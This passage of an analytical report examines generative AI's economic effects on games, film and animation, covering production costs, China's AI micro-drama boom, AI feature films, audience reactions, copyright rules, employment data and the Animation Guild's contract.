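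The evidence is too weak to say that budget pressure predicts who adopts AI. Wren stated in *Report Reveals How Many New Steam Games Use Generative AI* that most of the notable games with an AI disclosure were independent and fairly cheap, but so are most games on Steam. A more useful comparison would be between the share of cheap games that disclose AI use and the share of expensive games that do. The GDC results don't give separate rates of use for small and large studios either. They do show that AI use varies a great deal with a person's job, which may matter more than the employer's budget. For example, a marketing manager can draft an announcement with a chatbot without having to meet the technical requirements that apply to game art and code.

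A company's budget may influence what it uses AI for. Small teams tend to talk about making things they couldn't otherwise afford. Large publishers talk about repetitive work and testing, which they already pay people to do, so their savings are more likely to come from having AI do some of that work instead.

### Measured savings and targets

Publishers have announced plenty of plans for AI but very few results. The figures below are the most specific.

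| Figure | What it applies to | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 minutes and less than $1, instead of one to two weeks and $2,400–4,800 | Drafting a production plan | AI time and cost measured; human time and cost estimated | Madanamootoo and Alla |
| 70% of tasks automated by the end of 2027 | Testing and debugging at Square Enix | Target | VGC |
| More than ¥3 billion a year | Reforms across Square Enix | Company forecast, not tied to AI | WN Hub |

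WN Hub's *Square Enix sees a 34.9% increase in operating income* links Square Enix's ¥3 billion figure to a reorganisation of the company's studios in Japan and overseas. The sum is about 1% of the company's expected annual sales of ¥298 billion. Square Enix has not said how much it expects to save by automating its testing.

The measured saving comes from *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026), which analysed 14 months of records from Gamers Home, a service that turns a description of a game into a production plan. The plan breaks the project into tasks and lists the skills and tools each one needs. The study compared the cost of a plan with the cost of one to two weeks of a producer's time at about $59 an hour. Madanamootoo co-founded Gamers Home, and the study did not test whether its plans were as good as a producer's.

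The comparison also leaves out the time needed to check the plan. If a producer spent eight hours checking it, that would cost $472, and the saving would fall from almost 100% to between 80% and 90%. On a game with a budget of $200,000, the remaining saving would be between 1% and 2% of the total. Many small developers never hire a producer, so the plan saves them no money and adds a cost of less than a dollar.

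## Works made almost entirely with AI, and whether audiences accept them

Some companies now use AI to generate nearly every image in a film or serial, though in most cases so far AI takes over only some tasks and people finish the work in the usual way. In China, these companies supply most new micro-dramas, serials made for phones in episodes of a minute or two. Cinema features made this way are still rare, and the first ones have yet to draw a large audience.

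### Shapiro's case for replacement

In 2024, the media analyst Doug Shapiro made the case for using AI to make entire works. He was responding to Ben Affleck, who later sold an AI company to Netflix and had said that AI would eventually cut production costs by about 30%, and that studios should then make more shows for the same money. Shapiro's *Why Ben Affleck is Probably Wrong* called 30% a decent estimate for a studio that adds AI to its existing process. He thought a company that rebuilt the process around AI could save much more.

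Shapiro estimated that the director, producers, top writers and stars take less than 20% of a blockbuster's budget. Everything else in a $200 million film costs $1.5 million to $2 million a minute, and he expected this to fall towards the cost of computing. Actors could perform in street clothes on a simple soundstage while software supplied the rest. Jon Erwin has since made *Moses* in a similar way.

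Savings on that scale would let newcomers compete with the studios. Shapiro drew on the business theorist Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, in which outsiders first win the least demanding customers with a cheap product, then improve it to win more demanding ones. Online creators such as the nursery-rhyme channel CoComelon and the YouTuber MrBeast had already done this in children's and unscripted programmes. AI would help them move into animation, science fiction, fantasy and horror, where audiences see few undisguised human faces.

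Only a tiny share of this new material would have to be good enough to compete with Hollywood. Shapiro estimated that Hollywood released 15,000 hours of film and television in a year, while people uploaded 300 million hours of video to YouTube. If 0.01% of those uploads could compete for the same viewers, they would amount to 30,000 hours, twice Hollywood's output. He also argued that quality is whatever people choose to watch, and that many viewers now care less about polish than about feeling close to the person on screen. One reader replied that the AI shorts Shapiro recommended had bored them, and that good storytelling would become more valuable as pictures became cheap to make.

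If Shapiro is right, AI-made works should spread from short, cheap formats into longer and more expensive ones, and conventional works in those formats should lose viewers or funding. His argument would be weakened if AI works were still limited to the cheapest formats after several years of better tools. It would also fail if the big studios used the same tools to stay ahead. A large number of AI works would be little evidence by itself, since people might watch them instead of other phone videos.

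### The cost of a finished minute

A model can generate a clip in minutes, but a finished minute of film needs many clips. Its cost is roughly:

cost per finished minute = 60 × p × n + labour

Here p is the price of one generated second and n is the number of seconds generated for each second used. Labour covers prompting, checking, editing and sound.

The makers of *La triste figura*, the Spanish short about Don Quixote, generated ten clips for each shot. If they used half of each good clip, they generated 20 seconds of video for every second in the film (n = 20). At an illustrative price of 20 cents a second, the computing would cost $240 per minute of film. Each minute has about 11 shots, so someone had to prompt and check about 110 clips. At ten minutes a clip and $25 an hour, that work would add about $460, and ten hours of editing and sound would add $250. The total would be about $950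 a minute, with computing making up a quarter of it.

The creator of the Chinese science-fiction serial *Guixu*, who worked alone and had no formal film training, spent about 2,000 yuan ($300) on computing for each finished minute, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). That is $5 per finished second, or 50 cents per generated second if the creator generated ten seconds for each one used. At that rate, the 12 episodes of about eight minutes each would have used 192,000 yuan of computing, almost all of the reported investment of 200,000 yuan, so the investment figure probably leaves out the creator's own time.

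Simpler videos cost less. *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (闫, 2026) reported that an office worker known online as A Yan spent 1,000 to 2,000 yuan on each three-minute episode of a series about Chinese gods and monsters. Fstoppers reported that the director Ash Koosha made the 135-minute *Odysseus: The Fall* largely alone in three months, on a budget in the mid five figures. The table compares these works with conventional ones and uses $50,000 for that budget.

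| Work | Made almost entirely with AI? | Reported cost | Length | Cost per minute | Source for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inside Out 2* | No | $200 million | 96 minutes | $2.1 million | The Irish Times |
| *Flow* | No | €3.5 million | 85 minutes | €41,000 | The Irish Times |
| Ordinary anime episode, 2023 | No | $224,000 | 24 minutes | $9,300 | Fuzi |
| *Where the Robots Grow* (2024) | Yes | About $700,000 | 87 minutes | $8,000 | Shapiro |
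| *Odysseus: The Fall* (2026) | Yes | About $50,000 | 135 minutes | $370 | Fstoppers |
| *Guixu* (2026) | Yes | $30,000 | 96 minutes | $310 | Xinhua |
| A Yan's episodes (2026) | Yes | $150–300 | 3 minutes | $50–100 | 闫 |

Shapiro described *Where the Robots Grow* as 99% cheaper than the average Pixar film. But it cost nearly as much per minute as an ordinary television anime, so the gap is due as much to Pixar's budgets as to AI. The 2026 works are far cheaper than either the film or television anime, even if counting their makers' unpaid time would double or triple their cost.

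Costs can also rise as producers compete. The film and television producer 陈琪 said that the cost of AI dramas had risen from 1,000 yuan a minute to 3,000 or even 5,000 in about half a year, and more for finer pictures (乐, 吕 and 陈 (2026), in *AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相*). Some companies now make a rough version with cheap tools and finish it with expensive ones. Higher model prices caused part of the increase, and the rest looks like the competition over quality that Sutton described.

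### Whole projects by AI agents

A producer who wants to replace a whole team needs AI that can both generate footage and finish the job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects, including video, animation and game work. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while the next best models in its table scored about 21%.

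The score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, but it averages very different kinds of work, so the success rate on animation or games could be much higher or lower. Freelance projects are also much smaller than a series. If a film consisted of ten such projects and an agent had a 41.3% chance of doing each one well, the agent would get all ten right about once in 7,000 attempts. A person who checks each part and orders another try can do far better, which is why even the cheapest AI serials still have someone in charge.

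### AI serials in China

Micro-dramas are close to what Shapiro meant by the low end of the market. Their episodes end on cliffhangers, and viewers often watch the first ones free and pay for the rest. Before AI took over, crews worked 18 to 20 hours a day to shoot the equivalent of a feature film in about a week, according to CNN's *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene* (2026). Huxiu's *从横店狂飙到好莱坞* (2026) relays one producer's account of a 60-episode costume drama that took five days and about 200,000 yuan to shoot and earned about 400,000 yuan.

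An AI-made micro-drama costs roughly a tenth as much as a live-action one, and a team can finish 100 episodes in three days. Companies released about 550,000 micro-dramas in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times as many as in all of 2025, and made more than 94% of them with AI, Xinhua reported. A six-person team that includes a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker makes *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, in which modern soldiers land in medieval China. The series reached 1,000 episodes and more than 4 billion views within three months.

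Most of these serials did not replace live-action ones, because there were never that many live-action serials to replace. New live-action releases fell 16%, from 1,934 a month at the start of the year to 1,629 in June, according to 乐 and colleagues. 闫 cites an industry association's count of 86,000 live-action dramas in the second quarter alone, but the regulator's figures imply at most about 33,000 in ten months, so the association must have counted differently.

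Filming probably fell by more than releases, which lag behind it. Hengdian, the country's main production base, received 4,016 micro-drama crews in 2025 and 1,499 in the first five months of 2026. Huxiu calls this a fall of at least half, but the monthly average for 2026 was only about 10% below that for 2025, so the halving more likely describes the months after the Spring Festival in February. Some companies cancelled live-action projects or switched entire projects to AI. A producer in Los Angeles, where crews also film micro-dramas for foreign audiences, said productions there had dropped from 30 or 40 a month to about eight.

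Producers also used AI to make serials that nobody would otherwise have filmed. One company in Zhejiang owned the rights to more than 300 novels but could afford to adapt few of them. Its chief director said AI cut the cost of a 90-minute drama by 70–80%.

Sources disagree about how much people watch AI serials. 凤凰网's *5个人里4个在看AI内容* (2026) relays a report that viewing time for AI dramas overtook that for live action on Hongguo, ByteDance's micro-drama app, in the first half of 2026. Of every five viewers there, two watched photorealistic AI dramas, two watched 3D animated serials and one watched live action. But 新浪剧评社's *AI短剧产量占比超95%播放量却不到4%* (2026) puts AI's share of plays in the first quarter at under 4%. The second source is weaker, but both could be roughly right if viewers switched quickly in the spring. Hongguo's ten most popular titles were all live action on 19 March, and only four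 were by 20 July.

Viewers' genre preferences fit Shapiro's prediction about faces. According to figures from the research firm QuestMobile, reported in *QuestMobile 2026年短剧营销行业报告* (杨, 2026), fantasy interested 82% of people who watched AI dramas but only 35% of micro-drama viewers overall. Romance was the most popular genre among viewers overall. Live action can still attract a large audience. The American series *Screen Time*, from the actor and producer Issa Rae's company, has had more than 150 million views.

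### Who earns money from the serials

The research firm DataEye expects AI serials to bring in 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) in 2026. The whole micro-drama market should exceed 120 billion yuan, according to an industry report cited in *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang, 2026). If both forecasts hold, AI serials would earn about a third of the market's revenue, though they account for more than 90% of its titles. DataEye's forecast may be low, since sales had already passed 22 billion yuan by the end of May.

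DataEye counts 98.7% of the 221,900 AI serials that appeared on ByteDance's Douyin in the first half of the year as loss-making, because they didn't reach the 50 million views it treats as the break-even point. The 2,886 serials that passed 50 million, including 1,055 that passed 100 million, drew at least 38% of all views. That estimate assumes each serial got only the minimum number of views for its group.

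A single threshold is too crude for works with such different budgets. One industry veteran told 乐 and colleagues that an ordinary serial now earns about 100 yuan per 10,000 plays. At that rate, a serial that cost 100,000 yuan would recover its budget after 10 million plays. More than 12,000 serials, or over 5%, reached that number. Most would still lose money, but Shapiro's argument doesn't depend on a high success rate, and a thousand big hits in six months is a lot of competition for conventional producers.

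The people who make the serials have not kept the savings. Ten thousand plays now earn less than the 800 to 1,000 yuan they once did, and many platforms have stopped guaranteeing a minimum payment. Overseas, an AI drama that costs 30,000 to 50,000 yuan to make may now sell to a platform for only 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, so its producer has to sell it several times to make a profit. A director at Qidian Interactive, an AI studio in Wuxi, said in Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) that the company was speeding up production to stay profitable as prices fell.

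Platforms and rights holders have done better. ByteDance owns both the apps where people watch and Seedance, one of the leading video models, so it can earn from a serial whether or not the producer does. The online publisher China Literature, which owns many novels, took in more than 430 million yuan from short dramas and AI animation in the first half of 2026, up 2.3 times from a year earlier. This is to be expected when everyone has the same tool, because the saving passes to whoever owns something that rivals can't generate.

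Government policy will affect how far replacement goes. China's broadcasting regulator requires a full human review of each work before release, and in November it began a two-month campaign against shoddy and formulaic dramas (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*). Human review costs as much for an AI serial as for a filmed one, so it narrows the relative cost gap between them. Some platforms have also set up funds for better live-action dramas.

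### AI features in cinemas

Longer films are a harder test. The producers of *Critterz*, an animated family film backed by OpenAI, planned to finish it in about nine months instead of three years, for under $30 million. That is about 15% of the budget of *Inside Out 2*, but several times the budget of *Flow*. They were using OpenAI's video model, Sora, to generate sequences when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The film missed its planned premiere at the Cannes festival in May, though buyers at the festival's market saw some footage.

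TNW's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* attributes the delay partly to the closure. That is plausible, but OpenAI planned to let other companies' software use Sora until 24 September, and the nine-month schedule was already very short. As of May the producers had not said what they were using instead of Sora, and Cannes in 2027 was the most obvious next chance for a premiere.

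A studio can usually keep using the version of an animation program it started with. But if an AI model runs only on its owner's computers, the owner can withdraw it halfway through a film, and another model will draw a slightly different face from the same prompt. Studios can protect themselves by keeping their own character designs and 3D layouts, testing a second model early, or choosing one they can download, but these precautions add to the cost of using AI. Prices could also rise. Sora used about $1 million of computing a day, so its customers may not have been paying what it cost to run.

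*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, billed as China's first AI feature for cinemas, took only 1.8 million yuan ($270,000) in its first 20 days. Its producer, BONA Film Group, called it an experiment and is making another. The contrast with the micro-dramas suggests that people who watch AI serials free on their phones may not buy a ticket for an AI film, though one weak film is not enough evidence to be sure.

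In the United States, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction anthology in which AI generated every image, opened in one Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. The director, Zack London, already had a large online following for his AI shorts. He said about 31 people worked on the film, in 60-hour weeks for a year, and human actors performed all the voices (Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026)). If all 31 had worked the whole year, they would have put in about 97,000 hours, or $2.4 million of labour at $25 an hour. The true figure is probably lower, but the film was not cheap compared with *Guixu*.

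Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, described the film as a possible test of how receptive audiences are. It is due to open widely on 22 January 2027. Its producer, Edward Saatchi, is presenting it to cinemas as animation and as "human-made". The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled in November that the film could not compete for the animated feature Oscar, the award that brought *Flow* to many people's attention, because the rules define animation as a human craft.

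A film as cheap to make as *Odysseus: The Fall* can recover its budget even if almost everyone who hears of it dislikes it. Koosha's studio announced the film three days before Christopher Nolan's $250 million *The Odyssey* reached cinemas, and online commenters called it "rancid slop". But at a rental price of $9.99, about 5,000 rentals would cover a budget of $50,000, before payment fees and advertising.

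### What audiences say and what they buy

People tend to rate a picture lower when they believe AI made it. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings and randomly labelled some of them as human-made. Participants rated the paintings labelled human-made higher, especially for depth and worth. Because the labels were random, the quality of the paintings can't explain the difference. However, the participants were judging pictures in an experiment and didn't have to spend money or an evening on them.

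The same person can criticize AI-made work and still watch it. Oksana, an actor in China who lost most of her work to AI, told a reporter that AI "can't convey emotion" and could never replace live actors. She also said she was "obsessed" with AI dramas and fell asleep listening to them (ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026)). She would probably be recorded as a critic in a survey, even though she would be among Hongguo's most loyal viewers.

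Sales are better evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Game Oracle found that Steam games with an AI disclosure get fewer reviews. Players may be boycotting these games, or the games may be worse, since a developer who saves money on art may also have spent less on everything else. Reviews are only a rough guide to sales, and people who dislike AI may be unusually willing to write reviews. *Crimson Desert* succeeded despite its AI placeholders, which suggests that players will overlook a little generated art in a game they want.

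*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), by the economists Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam, studies actual purchases on an online image marketplace that began to admit AI-made pictures. Total sales and the number of pictures on offer rose, while the number of sellers who didn't use AI fell. Buyers evidently valued the wider choice, and some of their purchases took sales from conventional artists. This supports Shapiro's view that falling costs help new suppliers displace old ones.

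However, marketplace images are a favourable case for AI. Someone choosing a picture of a handshake for a brochure mainly wants it to look right, and can judge that before paying. A film-goer pays first, gives up two hours and may care a lot about who made the film. Micro-dramas are more like the brochure picture, because an episode lasts about 90 seconds and a bored viewer can swipe to the next one.

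Peter Woodbridge and John O'Hare, who work with AI at a British creative studio, argue in *Dream Machine* (2026) that audiences reject AI material below a certain quality, whatever it costs. They call this limit the "slop ceiling". The Chinese figures partly fit this, since most AI serials attract little attention. But so do most conventional films and games, and better models will lift more works above any fixed standard of quality. An objection to AI itself would last longer, because better pictures would not remove it.

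Some people seem to value human effort even when the result is poor. *Niu Lai*, a crude Chinese cartoon about an ox made entirely by two people, earned 7,159 yuan in its first nine days in August 2026, then went viral when viewers called it "worse than AI", according to SAYS's *Chinese Animated Movie Goes Viral After Viewers Call It “Worse Than AI”*. In *Is animation having a punk rock moment?*, May (2026) took the queues that followed as a sign of how people view AI. Audiences could equally have come for the joke, and few producers could plan on repeating the film's success.

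### Copyright and human authorship

American copyright law protects only what a human created. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. The Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over a picture to make them its author.

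A person can still hold copyright in what they add. If an artist draws a character and the drawing remains recognisable in the generated picture, copyright covers that part. It can also cover later changes and the way someone selects and arranges generated material. The Office had already applied this reasoning in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with pictures from the image model Midjourney. It protected the text and the arrangement of the pages, but not the individual pictures.

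Nobody could legally copy the whole of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, because people performed the voices and made the music. But if a creature came entirely from a prompt, a rival might be able to print it on a T-shirt or put it in a game without paying, unless another law, such as trademark, prevented this.

That lowers the value of a generated work to anyone who hopes to earn money from its characters, as Mushi did from Astro Boy merchandise. Suppose a company expects a film to earn $10 million from viewers and $5 million from toys. If copying would halve the toy income, the film is worth $2.5 million less. If artists could design the main characters by hand for $300,000, and their designs stayed visible on screen, the company would do better to pay them, even if a model could produce equally good designs for nothing. Arcana Labs' plan for *The Furry Wild West*, in which artists create the characters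 and AI animates them, would fit this reasoning.

The rule matters less for a micro-drama that earns most of its money within weeks. 乐 and colleagues found that different companies had made several versions of most AI hits, with new names and altered subplots. Copyright gives limited help against such imitation because it doesn't protect the general idea of a story, even one written by a person. Chinese courts have been more generous to people who use AI. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in a picture he had generated, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. The images in a Chinese serial could therefore be protected in China but not in the United States.

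## Jobs, pay and union contracts

American film and television production has lost about a third of its jobs since 2022. AI cannot have caused most of that decline, because much of it came before AI could do useful production work. The clearest evidence that AI takes work from artists comes from websites where they find clients or show their pictures. Union contracts give actors more control over AI than they give the people who draw.

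### Employment since 2022

*AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026), an article for Duke University, states that production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. The figure comes straight after one for Los Angeles County, but it almost certainly describes the whole country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) reports 289,100 jobs in American film and video production in October 2022 and a preliminary 185,200 in February 2026, a fall of 36%. Annual averages are a fairer measure, because October 2022 was the highest month of the decade and February 2026 was the lowest since the summer of 2020. The average for 2025 was 31% below the average for 2022.

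Los Angeles has lost a similar share. The county's job figures below come from *All Employees* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The number of on-location filming days in 2022 is from The Washington Times (2026), and the number for 2025 is from FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* (2026). The count of scripted films and series is from TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*.

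| Los Angeles | 2022 | Later figure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording jobs | 149,900 | 101,100 (2025) | −33% | FRED |
| Days of on-location filming | 36,792 | 19,694 (2025) | −46% | The Washington Times, FilmLA |
| Scripted productions | 228 | 157 (2024) | −31% | TheWrap |

Jobs fell less than filming did. If studios had mainly used AI to make the same number of films with fewer people, jobs would have fallen faster than filming. The comparison is rough, because the job count includes cinema staff and others who do not work on location. It is also of little use for animation, which has no filming days. But it supports the explanation in To Vima's *L.A.’s Entertainment Economy Is Looking Like a Disaster Movie* that jobs were lost mainly because Hollywood is making less.

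The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause. By January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, American production already had 55,700 fewer jobs than at its peak, more than half of the eventual fall. Jobs fell again during the writers' and actors' strikes that year and then partly recovered. Production lost 35,500 jobs between February 2024 and February 2025, but only 12,100 over the next twelve months, when AI video was much better.

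More recent figures are mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* put employment in that wider category, which includes cinemas, at a preliminary 328,400 in October 2026, almost the same as in July. Over the same months, the unemployment rate among people who had last worked in the industry rose from 7.9% to 19.3%. The job count comes from employers' payrolls, so it misses freelancers. The unemployment rate comes from a household survey that includes few film workers, so it can jump by chance.

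None of these totals can show what has happened to animators. The Animation Guild, the Hollywood animators' union, represented a little over 5,000 people in early 2024. If a tenth of them lost their jobs, the national production figure would fall by about 0.3%, and it often moves by far more than that in a month. Effects artists are even harder to track this way because much of their work is done outside the United States.

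Layoffs have been widespread in games. In GDC's survey, 28% of respondents had lost a job in the past two years, as had 33% of those in the United States. Many of them will have found other jobs, so these figures don't measure the fall in employment. Two-thirds of people at AAA studios said their company had laid people off, compared with one-third at independent studios. Part of that difference is due to size, because a company with 3,000 employees is much more likely to lay off at least one person than a company with five.

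### Causes other than AI

Otis College (2026), an art school that reports on California's creative industries each year, attributed recent job losses mainly to restructuring, pressure on costs and changes in what people watch, rather than to AI. Streaming companies had rushed to add programming and then cut back. Film, television and sound jobs in Los Angeles fell another 10% in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

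Otis estimated that the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025, while the industries around them lost support staff. If AI were replacing artists on a large scale, the opposite would be more likely. However, the estimate is partly a forecast, and it covers everyone from photographers to web designers, so the number of film artists could still have fallen.

Interest rates rose just as the streaming boom ended. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. An increase of five percentage points adds $10 million to the cost of borrowing $100 million for two years. Borrowing also became more expensive for games companies, many of which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

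The strikes of 2023 stopped much of Hollywood's production for months and distorted a measure of its productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in film and sound recording rose by 21% that year. Studios kept earning money from films and series they had already made while many of the people who make new ones were on strike. Without that context, the increase could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

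Much work has also moved abroad. According to Variety's *Hollywood's Mass Exodus* (2026), 81 countries now encourage filming to develop their economies, and Britain spent $2.2 billion on film and television subsidies in 2024. A producer of the American Civil War series *The Gray House* said filming in Romania cost at most two-thirds as much as filming in Virginia. That saving of at least a third is nearly three times the 12% in the earlier example of an AI-assisted film, and it needed no new technology. Animation has moved too, and Cartoon Brew reported on a study of what California lost when Disney shifted production of *Moana 2* to Canada.

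Some of the work leaving California goes to other states. California's share of American film and sound jobs has dropped from about 45% in the 1990s to below 30%, according to the FRED Blog's *Is California losing its dominance in the film industry?* But Georgia, which had won much of that work, is down nearly 50% from its 2022 peak, Variety reported, so other states have not absorbed all the work Los Angeles lost.

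Mergers cut jobs because the combined company does not need two of every department. Before Paramount bought Warner Bros. Discovery, an economic study warned that the deal could put thousands of job-years (one job lasting one year) at risk in Los Angeles County, according to Cartoon Brew's *New Report Warns Paramount-WBD Merger Could Devastate Los Angeles’ Production Workforce*. A company that has borrowed heavily for a merger also has more reason to use AI to reduce its staff, so job losses caused by mergers and by AI can't always be separated, even within one company.

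### Studies that try to isolate AI

Researchers can better isolate AI's effect by comparing two groups that faced the same economy but differed in how much of their work AI could do. Suppose job advertisements for concept artists fall by 30% while those for costume makers at the same studios fall by 20%. The end of the streaming boom hurt both groups, so AI may account for the extra ten percentage points. The method fails if something else hurt concept artists more, such as studios deciding to buy concept art abroad.

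*Who Is AI Replacing?* made this kind of comparison with job posts on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills. Image generators led to a 17% fall in posts for image-related work. The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid better, but more freelancers competed for each one.

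The study is good evidence that AI reduced demand for freelance artists, at least in the short run. It is weaker evidence about studios, because a series needs the same character in hundreds of shots. But the study measured the effect of early image generators, and current ones can do much more.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examined the importance of consistency more directly, using posts on Pixiv, a website for anime and manga-style art. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who did not use AI as a main tool posted significantly fewer pictures. Comic artists were less affected, because the pictures in a comic have to match one another closely. The illustrators' work also received less attention, measured by bookmarks, which can reduce their income.

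Animators and effects artists have the same protection as comic artists, but it weakens as models get better at keeping a character consistent. The study measured posts and bookmarks, not pay, so it can't show whether an illustrator who stopped posting found a better job or gave up.

Official data may soon make similar comparisons easier in film and games. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) introduced categories for comparing occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* already compares creative occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and combines payroll records with household surveys that include freelancers. A measure based on language models suits scriptwriters better than animators, whose work depends more on image and video models.

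### The forecast for 2026

In CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), Adam Fowler estimated that AI would disrupt more than 100,000 American film, television and animation jobs by 2026. The consultancy surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries in November and December 2023. Half of them worked in film, television, animation or broadcasting. Respondents estimated what share of jobs in their division AI would consolidate or replace within three years, and CVL combined their answers with official data on employment and skills.

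| Industry | Jobs in 2023 | Jobs disrupted by 2026 (forecast) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 118,500 | 21.4% |
| Games | 390,500 | 52,400 | 13.4% |

CVL counted a job as disrupted if AI would affect enough of its tasks for an employer to merge it with another job, replace it with a different one or eliminate it. If a studio combines the jobs of a modeller and a texture artist, two jobs count as disrupted, even if both people stay and share the new work. CVL warned that the number of jobs lost would not necessarily match its total. The figure is too low because it leaves out freelancers, and it is a poor guide to total employment because it leaves out any new jobs that AI might create.

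The labour groups that paid for the study had an interest in the result, and NAB Amplify reported that they meant to use it in their contract negotiations. The respondents were managers, not union members, so the funders' interest does not make the survey wrong. But 75% of respondents said AI had already helped to cut or merge jobs, which is hard to reconcile with only 25% having an AI programme in place and another 47% planning one or just starting. More people reported an effect on jobs than had started or planned a programme. Some may have counted informal use of chatbots or changes they expected to make.

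The forecast date has arrived, but employment totals can't show whether the forecast was right. Film and video production lost about 42,600 jobs between December 2023 and February 2026. Even if AI had caused all of those losses, they would equal only 36% of the 118,500 jobs in the forecast. However, CVL's category is much broader than production, and new hiring may have offset larger losses. Still, the figure was probably too high as a forecast of lost jobs, though it could be close as a forecast of jobs that would change. Finding out would require surveying the same kinds of employers again about which jobs they had merged or cut.

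### The loss of junior work

AI can also make a job worse, or less useful as training, without eliminating it. Of the companies in CVL's survey that had started to adopt AI, 51% said it had introduced new tasks and 43% said it had reduced time spent on repetitive ones. Artists who spoke to Variety VIP+, a research service for the entertainment business, feared that studios would limit them to cleaning up AI output.

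That change can lower pay even if everyone keeps their job. The in-betweener who earns about ¥410 an hour is paid ¥225 a drawing. If the studio instead paid ¥100 to correct a generated drawing, and each correction took 20 minutes, the artist would earn ¥300 an hour, 27% less, while finishing more drawings. The studio's labour cost per drawing would fall by more than half, because it would gain from both the faster work and the lower hourly pay.

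CVL Economics expected entry-level jobs to be the most vulnerable. It warned that having fewer of these jobs now would leave fewer people qualified for more senior ones over the next 10 to 20 years. Beginners would also miss the chance to meet colleagues and learn how a production works. People from less wealthy families would lose the most, because they have often used these jobs to get into the industry.

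Suppose an animation studio will need five new senior artists in ten years, and 40% of its beginners stay and become good enough. It has to hire 12 or 13 beginners today. If AI does most of the routine work and the studio hires only four, it will probably end up with one or two senior artists. It could recruit the rest from rivals, unless they have made the same cut. Each studio has an incentive to let others pay for training, because a newly trained artist can leave for a competitor.

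This damage may only be starting, because junior effects artists interviewed in Auckland's 2025 study were still rotoscoping by hand. In games, beginners already face a hard market. GDC found that 74% of the students it surveyed were worried about their job prospects. They mentioned the lack of entry-level jobs, AI, and competition from laid-off workers with more experience.

Some studios would argue that they can't find enough junior artists. This is a serious argument in Japan, where the labour shortage has come with a drop in quality, according to Cartoon Brew. A generated in-between doesn't take work from anyone if the studio had nobody to draw it. But many people leave because the pay is low, and a studio that automates the work has less reason to raise wages. The argument is much weaker in Los Angeles and in games, where experienced people are looking for work.

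Even in Japan, automation only postpones the problem unless studios find another way to train people. A studio could let AI draw routine in-betweens and move beginners on to simple key frames sooner. Senior animators, who are already scarce, would then have to spend more time correcting and teaching.

### The Animation Guild's contract

A union contract can give workers part of the saving from AI through higher pay, or it can protect their jobs by limiting how employers use AI. The Animation Guild's 2024 contract does more to raise pay than to limit the use of AI. It raises minimum pay by 7%, 4% and 3.5% over three years. But if AI cut an artist's paid hours by 30%, a 7% raise would leave that artist with about 25% less income.

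The contract lets a studio require artists to use generative AI, according to Variety VIP+'s *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*. Producers have to meet artists who raise concerns about an AI system but do not have to follow their advice. Hollywood's screenwriters had won the right to refuse to use AI in 2023. Context reported that earlier Animation Guild contracts required studios to retrain workers on new tools and restricted the replacement of entire teams. Such rules would not prevent a studio from using AI to cut a team from ten people to six.

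The union also failed to stop studios from training models on the work their artists deliver. A studio can take a general image model and train it further on one artist's character designs, a process called fine-tuning, so that it produces new characters in the same style. The studio could then use the model for a second season without hiring that artist again. Sam Tung, who served on the union's negotiating committee, compared this to "digging your own grave".

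Jon Lam, a storyboard artist at Riot Games, wants contracts to distinguish between delivering a drawing and delivering "a digital version of your skills". An artist could then agree to deliver the drawing and either charge more for the digital version or refuse to provide it. A famous designer might get such a clause, but a beginner with no other offers would find it hard to insist on one.

Members approved the contract, though Cartoon Brew reported a large number of detractors. The union has since tried to use the consultation process. According to The Animation Guild (2026), its AI committee was preparing to meet Amazon in March 2026 and planned meetings with DreamWorks and Sony after hearing reports of AI use. The committee also heard from a company whose tool tracks when AI companies' datasets include particular artwork. The tool could help artists prove how a company had used their work,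 but the contract would still allow a studio to train on work it owns.

### Actors' agreements and the next negotiations

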